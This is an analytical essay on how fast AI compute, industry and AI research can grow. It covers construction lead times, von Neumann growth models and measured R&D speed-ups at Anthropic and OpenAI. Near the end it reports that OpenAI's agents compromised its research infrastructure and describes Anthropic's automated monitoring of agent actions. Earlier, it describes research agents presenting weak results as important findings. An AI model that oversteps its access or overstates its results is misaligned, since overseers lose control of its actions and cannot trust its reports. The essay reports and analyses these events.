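| New chip factory | 2.5 to 3 years | Permits and preparation bring the total to 4 to 5 years |

Electricity often causes the longest delay. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the average wait for power is four years, according to the property company JLL. Archdesk, a construction software company, quotes JLL estimates of about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam for a new 50-megawatt site. But Epoch AI finds that the biggest AI projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, partly because their developers look for places where they can get power quickly.

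The industry supplier Introl puts the wait for a transformer at 128 to 144 weeks, about ten times as long as a factory needs to make one, so most of the wait is time in a queue. Gas turbines have a similar backlog. More factories could shorten these queues, but manufacturers will only build them if they expect the orders to continue.

Chipmakers have to wait for specialised machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI's list doesn't cover memory chips or packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. Memory chips are made in similar factories, so adding capacity probably takes about two years in an existing plant and four or more in a new one. Packaging lines use less demanding equipment and may be quicker to add. A shortage of either would leave companies with processors they couldn't use.

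Permits can take longer than construction. American federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but Epoch AI expected them to matter less in the current political climate. Developers can also apply before they have raised the money. Local opposition is harder to plan for. Introl counts 54 local moratoriums that have blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects.

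### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI took 122 days to build the first phase of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, when one to two years would have been normal. The site had more than 100,000 H100 chips. xAI had tried to rent chips from Oracle to train its Grok 3 model, but decided that it could move faster with its own.

Those 122 days can cover only part of the hardware loop. Processing the silicon for a chip takes about 90 days, so if a chip had been started on the first day of construction, only a month would have remained for packaging, testing, delivery and installation. xAI must have relied largely on chips that were already in production, in factories that others had spent years building. It also needed power it could get within months.

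Larger sites take longer. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI projected Colossus 2, also in Memphis, would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of five sites due to reach that size in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that once a building has its roof, fitting it out, installing the racks and connecting the network typically takes another 150 days.

### Doubling capacity faster than anyone can build a site

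Computing capacity can double in less time than a data centre takes to build, because companies start the next sites before they finish the current ones. If capacity doubles every nine months and each site takes two years to build, capacity in two years will be 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, times today's. The sites that will supply the increase must already be under way, so their planned capacity must total more than five times the capacity now in use. If each site took four years, that total would have to be about 39 times the capacity in use.

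Investors have to commit money to all of these projects long before the projects earn anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If ten gigawatts were in use and each project took two years, the sites under way would cost about $2.3 trillion.

Epoch AI's forecast expected investors to be cautious, financing one stage and waiting to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time, because it requires data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

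The forecast is right that longer projects make mistakes more expensive, but investors have so far been less cautious than it assumed. Yearly spending on AI infrastructure had reached nearly a trillion dollars by late 2026, and new chip capacity was still doubling about every nine months. This pace can last only while investors are willing to pay for growth years in advance. If they stopped, each stage could begin only after the previous one had earned the money for it, and building times would limit growth much more.

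### Moving software, chips and power

Some parts of the AI loop are much easier to move than others. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. A company could copy it to another continent in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

Chips are so valuable for their weight that transport by air or road hardly affects their price. A server with eight leading chips costs about $275,000. If it weighs 130 kilograms and air freight costs $10 a kilogram, flying it to a data centre adds $1,300, or 0.5 per cent, to its cost. In 1695, carting coal 18 kilometres from a Midlands pit doubled its price.

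Power equipment is more like the old heavy goods. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, so it may need a ship, a special railway wagon and a route with strong enough bridges. Electricity moves almost instantly, but it needs a line, which may take years to build. The main obstacle is often the wait for a connection rather than the cost of transmission.

Developers therefore build data centres where power is easier to get. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that some of the largest planned American sites are in the Midwest and South, where natural gas is more plentiful and there is less red tape. Distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the network takes to carry it. At Lordstown in Ohio, one of OpenAI's Stargate projects uses a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI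 Stargate*. The site will probably be limited to 0.3 gigawatts, and Lordstown has since banned further data centres.

Mine owners had a similar reason to put Newcomen's wasteful engines beside the pits, where coal was cheap. Data centres can locate near their fuel more easily than textile mills could, because mills also had to bring in cotton and send out cloth. Data centre developers are also usually trying to save time rather than money. In a financial model in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, the time needed to get power mattered most, although policy debates tend to emphasise energy prices and taxes.

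By a rough calculation, a one-month delay in using the hardware costs about as much as a year's electricity. If $30 billion of hardware has a useful life of five years, each idle year wastes $6 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. Running a gigawatt of servers for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.5 billion at an assumed $60 each.

### The von Neumann growth rate

All of these times apply to an economy in which people do much of the building and consume most of the output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes that if AI and robots did all the work, output could double roughly every year, even with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

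He bases this on the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. Each industry's output then has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

For many industries at once, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses, D the equipment it wears out, and B the equipment it needs in place. g is the growth rate, so an economy growing at 10 per cent a year has to add 10 per cent to its equipment each year. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which the equation balances without any industry having negative output.

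In an invented economy with only two industries, steel and machines, each industry needs one installed machine for every unit it makes a year. Each new machine uses half a unit of steel, and nothing wears out. If one machine makes steel and two make machines, the economy produces one unit of steel a year, enough for two new machines. Its stock of three machines therefore grows at a rate of two-thirds a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are built, split between the industries in the same proportion, the stock doubles in about 12 months.

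If two machines made steel and one made machines, the stock of machines would at first grow by one-third a year, and most of the steel would be wasted. The economy would have to use its new machines to make more machines before it could grow at the maximum rate.

### An estimate from 398 American industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 sectors of the American economy. Government tables for 2017 record what each sector bought from the others, and Binder combined them with data on how much equipment each used and how fast it wore out. In the model, he then replaced the workers in every job with computing, plus robot bodies at $30,000 each for physical jobs.

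The next table adds one cost at a time. In the first column of results, factories keep their present hours. In the second, they run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate and doubling time, present hours | Growth rate and doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 a year, 1.1 years | 0.85 a year, 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 a year, 1.2 years | 0.79 a year, 0.9 years |
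| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 a year, 1.4 years | 0.70 a year, 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 a year, 1.5 years | 0.59 a year, 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 a year, 3.0 years | 0.32 a year, 2.2 years |

The delays in the fourth row average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. They are shorter than many current construction times, partly because builders use materials gradually, so those installed last sit idle for almost no time, and partly because Binder assumes that robot crews would work around the clock. If the delays averaged two years for buildings and six months for equipment, output would double in about 18 months, before counting any consumption or higher mining costs.

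Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the series' simplest model, equipment produces a fraction k of its own value in new equipment each year, and each addition takes a fixed time to install. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−g × delay).

If capital produces its own value in new capital each year (k = 1), it doubles every eight months when new capital starts producing immediately, and every 15 months when there is a one-year delay. If capital were ten times as productive, it would double in 25 days without the delay but in nearly five months with it. Burtsev's limit on AI research is also caused by delay.

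Today's economy is also far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Construction would have to rise from about 5 to 20 per cent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest route to that mix that doesn't reduce anyone's consumption. On that route, electricity and other utilities would grow slowest of the essential industries, taking around four years to double and about two more to double again. AI companies have increased their electricity use faster than that because they started with a small share of the total supply and could take a larger one.

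A later part of the series uses production methods better suited to cheap robot labour and gets doubling times of four to eight months. This result is less certain because some of the inputs are an AI model's engineering estimates, which are not based on measurements.

### Three stages of automation

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, expects physical production to speed up in three stages.

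In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. It might watch through a worker's phone camera, give advice on each task and coordinate whole factories. Forethought guesses that better workers and more manual labour would each double output, while better-run firms would triple it. Together these would raise output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds down to about tenfold. This would be a one-time gain, since there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

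The second stage is fully autonomous factories, in which robots make more robots and everything else they need. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. In one of its calculations, American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so it could double that capital in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this time, but building new factories would add to it.

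The third stage would be nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things. Forethought uses living things to guess how fast such machines could multiply, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complex self-replicating things can double quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could design a machine to do it. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that *The Industrial Explosion* underestimates how long a solar-powered factory would need to collect the energy to copy itself.

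Forethought expects this physical loop to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly, because it would take years to build millions of robots.

### Why consumption and labour slowed Britain

An economy can grow slowly even if its equipment can reproduce itself quickly. Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital, makes 100 units of output a year and uses 15 of them to replace what wears out. If people consume 80, only 5 are left to add to the capital stock, which therefore grows by 5/300, or 1.7 per cent, a year.

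| What people do | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Consume 80 units | 1.7% | 42 years |
| Consume 40 units | 15% | 4.6 years |
| Consume nothing | 28% | 2.4 years |
| Consume any of these amounts, but every machine needs a worker and the workforce grows 1% a year | At most 1% of use | 69 years |

In the last row, saving more doesn't help because the extra machines would stand idle. The two limits also reinforce each other, since nobody has much reason to invest in machines without workers to run them. Binder points out that people today consume about four-fifths of output and most of the rest replaces old capital.

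British coal depended on workers in much the same way. Clark and Jacks estimate that mining productivity rose by only about 0.1 per cent a year, so nearly all the growth in output required more labour and materials. Coal output doubled every 33 years, while England's population, averaged over three centuries, took more than a century to double, so mines had to draw most of their extra workers from other jobs. This was possible because mining was a small industry, but the whole economy could not grow that way.

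Slow construction also looks less important under the equation for delays. Suppose British coal grew entirely by reinvestment, with five years between spending the money and getting the coal. Growth of 2.1 per cent a year then implies a k of 2.3 per cent. If owners could have opened every pit instantly, the doubling time would have fallen only from 33 to 30 years. Even if the delay had been ten years, removing it would have shortened the doubling time only to 27 years.

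This is a much smaller gain than in the earlier calculation, where each turn added 11 per cent to output no matter how short the turn became. That assumption may suit a new algorithm that a company can use at once, but it overstates the gain from a pit, because finishing a pit sooner doesn't increase the amount of coal it yields each year.

The American tables also give some support to this view. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have replaced workers with ever more equipment. Older methods tied up less capital, so they could have expanded faster if labour had been unlimited. America in 1947 was very different from Georgian Britain, but the trend suggests that primitive equipment alone does not explain slow growth.

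According to *Explosive Growth from Substitution*, a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson explains much of the Industrial Revolution's growth by the economy's reduced dependence on land. Coal replaced woodland but not miners or smiths, so Britain could grow beyond the limits of its land but still needed people for each new mine and workshop. Full automation would also remove the limit set by labour.

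### Objections to yearly doubling

Chipmaking is one of the harder cases for Binder's estimate. Data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output in his fastest-growing economy, and robot manufacturing 1.4 per cent. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not slow growth significantly. But in his own series, such a rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 to 18 months, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

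But a shortage is different from a high price. Even a breakdown into 398 sectors is too coarse to show that one company makes most of the specialised equipment for advanced chips, and that its suppliers would also have to expand. Binder argues that long order times mostly reflect queues, which extra production would clear. He includes the time needed to process chips and start up a factory, but assumes that AI could cut start-up time to about a third of its present length and eliminate regulatory delays. If chip factories still took four years, the rest of industry might grow quickly while AI ran short of computing power.

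Raw materials are less of an obstacle, apart from oil. Mining a ton of copper or nickel would take perhaps two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, but mining is a small part of the economy. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. In the series, an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months at the costs projected for 2030, and a nuclear-powered one in about 17 months. Four hours of storage would not last through a night, so the solar figure is probably optimistic.

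Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent it, because the profits would be enormous and any state that refused would lose out to its neighbours. This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary factories but weaker for chips, because a permissive country would still need equipment from the few places that make it, and their governments could block exports.

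The estimate also depends on robots that nobody has built. Forethought reported in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and that the world's total number of robots had taken six years to double. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to run a steelworks. Binder replies that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the main thing missing is a good enough controller. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also learn to operate a robot, though he says current systems are not close to that.

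One reason to expect a longer wait, according to Forethought, is that recordings of physical work are much more expensive to collect than documents and computer files. Binder's calculation starts only after AI has overcome this problem. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

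Automation might also leave a few tasks for people to do. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because workers would move to those tasks from the automated ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. But displaced workers would have to learn the remaining task, and some skills take years to acquire.

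## Whether AI can replace scarce skilled researchers

AI now does much of the engineering in AI research, but people still choose most of the questions and judge the answers. Unlike an artisan, a trained model can be copied many times, but copying only relieves a shortage of skills the model has. The evidence on whether models have research judgement is mixed. Even so, an outside review estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

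Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If AI could do the researchers' work, a company would save money and could expand its research without waiting for universities to produce more graduates.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

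Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

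If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that solves the problem.

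Success rates on individual tasks are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include much of the most exploratory research.

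Agents have already replaced some scarce expertise at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output, and people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Two research projects that agents could not complete

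Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole projects instead of separate tasks. The projects took their central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

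The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Originality was a lesser weakness, as the reviewers gave it 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, but tested them on small datasets they had written by hand or generated, then presented weak negative results as important findings.

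They also managed the projects badly. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach after that. They finished hours early, with more than half of the budget for running the model unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later identified. In dozens of rounds, they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. In these projects, AI was better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them. A human who redirected the work after each review, much as OpenAI's researchers do when they intervene in longer tasks, might have got much more out of the agents.

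This was a small test, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Conference reviewing is also unreliable, and two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the scores were low enough to leave little doubt about the outcome, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. It is less clear whether newer models would fail in the same ways.

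Other tests of judgement favour AI more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Choosing a good next step or proposing a good idea is easier to test than running a project for months, and AI may have learned the shorter tasks first.

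AI also tends to do best where a computer can check the answer. In one test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model has to rerun a published paper's code and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 but had reached top marks 15 months later.

If AI mainly improves the parts of a system that are easy to check, total progress may soon stall. Suppose a model's computation is divided equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computation to 55 per cent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even unlimited improvement to that process could only double overall efficiency. Researchers would then have to improve the other process without AI.

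### Whether research has become faster

Many claims about speed come from asking staff how much AI helps them. In April 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A wider survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. By October, Anthropic employees in informal Slack polls reported gains of about 12 times with the most capable internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

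These surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at the company in May 2026 and criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also cited research showing that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity gain would not give the speed of research as a whole, which also depends on computing. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. It also cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which the figure is about eight times.

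The table shows the overall pace of research that each of these views implies, assuming that a given percentage gain in the speed of labour always has the same percentage effect on progress, as it does when the elasticity of substitution is 1.

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Overall pace if labour is 4 times as fast | Overall pace if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times, Redwood Research | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
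| 8 times, AI Futures Project | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times, Anthropic | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the overall pace more directly, using 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that the overall pace on well-defined tasks was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

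METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which staff still used mainly as an assistant. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level.

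The public cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledges that even the evidence it saw could be interpreted in several ways.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or part of its measured gain may be chance. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

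Anthropic's own assessments changed quickly during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August the company said that its models had not reached this threshold. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card, or technical report, released with Claude Opus 5.5. It later gave a figure of 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

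By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed it. The change from "not reached" to "perhaps already crossed" reflects both newer models and different interpretations of uncertain data. The policy also refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks.

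In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmarks imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts had predicted.

Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies. Their findings are also compatible, because a research team could double its pace by giving AI many short tasks even if none of its agents could run a week-long project alone. Naam's evidence is therefore more relevant to when AI could replace researchers than to whether it already makes them faster.

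### How strong the feedback is

Research that is twice as fast because of AI will not necessarily keep accelerating. That depends on feedback strength, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly from three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × capability response > 1.

They take the returns as 1 and the capability response as 6.5. The middle quantity must then be above 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. One more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

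The returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 estimate based on older models. The effort figure should average the growth of human staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by their shares of spending, which nobody outside the companies knows. The formula also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it becomes less reliable if progress speeds up.

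Growing use of AI researchers could change the result. Suppose they account for 20 per cent of research spending and the computing that runs them grows tenfold a year, while other inputs triple. Total effort then grows 3.8-fold a year. If efficiency still only triples, the returns fall to 0.82 and the required gain rises to 19 per cent.

The capability response measures how much a more efficient algorithm improves the model. Its value here is about 6.5, meaning that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to an index on which each point is a 2.7-fold increase in capability. Cunningham and colleagues took the 6.5 from the effect of training compute and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. The figure may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because many past methods worked best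 in larger models.

The table shows how the required gain changes with these inputs. The 1.89 is the earlier estimate for language models, and in the last row the effect of algorithms on capability is halved.

| Returns to research | Capability response | Gain in research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 1.89 | 6.5 | 8% |
| 0.82 | 6.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 3.25 | 31% |

The actual productivity gain per point is the least certain quantity. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, the average gain was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

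They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also a self-reported gain from Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the points, and it covers only staff productivity, which is one part of research effort. If labour and computing had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, quadrupling labour would only double research effort, an increase of 4.4 per cent per point.

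The average also hides any recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point. The newest Slack polls suggest a recent increase, with employees reporting twice the benefit from the latest internal model that they had from Mythos 5. A real doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. However, METR treated those polls as very weak evidence.

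Spending offers another way to estimate the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Under their assumptions, the gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI's share of research spending. If AI accounted for 10 per cent of spending, one point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to total effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI would have to account for at least half of spending. The data are old, but the result makes it harder to believe that feedback was already self-sustaining when companies spent most of their research budgets on people and experiments.

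This model also provides a check on METR's result. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the index rises by about 17 points a year (6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3)). Doubling that pace without faster growth in compute would require efficiency to grow about 40-fold a year. Increasing the pace 1.4 times, Lorica's lower figure, would require efficiency to grow only about 8.5-fold. A jump from threefold to 40-fold would be enormous, which is a reason for caution about the higher estimate, although the model may also be wrong.

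In a note for METR, two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how AI capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Electricians and technicians

A better AI researcher cannot wire a data centre or install a lithography machine. American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices, not much less than the seven years once common for British craftsmen. In July 2023 the chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, and the company planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

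Training alone could not supply enough workers for the present pace of construction. The total computing power of AI chips has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. Computing per watt rises about 40 per cent a year, so the power the chips need grows about 1.9-fold a year. If demand for electricians grew at the same rate, it would rise about 12-fold during a four-year apprenticeship. Developers would have to hire most of those electricians away from other construction work.

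This can continue for some time because data centres are still a small share of construction. AI could also help less experienced workers do more, and factories could assemble more equipment before shipping it. But a shortage of electricians would affect the hardware loop much more than the software loop.

### How review and pauses slow the loop

Human review takes up a larger share of each turn of the research loop as AI speeds up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

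For example, suppose a change to the training software takes six days to write, two to review and two to test. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 days to 4.6, and review's share of it rises from 20 to 43 per cent. Even instant writing would leave four days of review and testing. Review could also take longer, because a team that writes ten times as many changes gives its reviewers ten times as much to read.

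Companies can avoid part of this delay by having AI do the checking. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. This kind of monitoring hardly slows research, but it relies on automated systems to select which cases people see.

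Human review is therefore partly a technical limit and partly a choice. A company could let AI approve all of its code now and accept the risk of missing a serious error. Companies that keep human review could spend less time on it if AI reviewers became reliable enough to trust. In the NeurIPS projects, AI reviewers found many of the real flaws, which gives some hope, but missing a flaw in a safety monitor could do much more harm than missing one in a conference paper.

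Security problems caused longer delays in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. By the rough timings used earlier, a two-week pause would lengthen a seven-week turn of post-training by about 29 per cent, or a 19-week turn with a new base model by about 11 per cent. A single pause would take up less than 4 per cent of a year.

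When a lab pauses work on one model, it can use the chips for others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent. Computing for other models grew by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers could keep testing ideas on other models, though some of those ideas might not have worked in Astra.

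OpenAI chose these pauses because it lacked safeguards it considered good enough. Adding computing or research staff would not automatically provide them. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with more capable systems, and that such systems may be harder to monitor. If so, a company that insists on adequate safeguards may have to wait longer with each new model, even as AI speeds up the rest of its research.

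Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a similar call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

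Local opposition can also slow the loop against the companies' wishes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations mainly delay new chips, whereas a pause in training delays software too.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent faster progress over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. If METR is right, deliberate delays could matter more than technical ones in the short term, but they would be hard for one company to sustain. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change which company leads, and it wants a system that would let several laboratories in different countries verify that the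 others had stopped.
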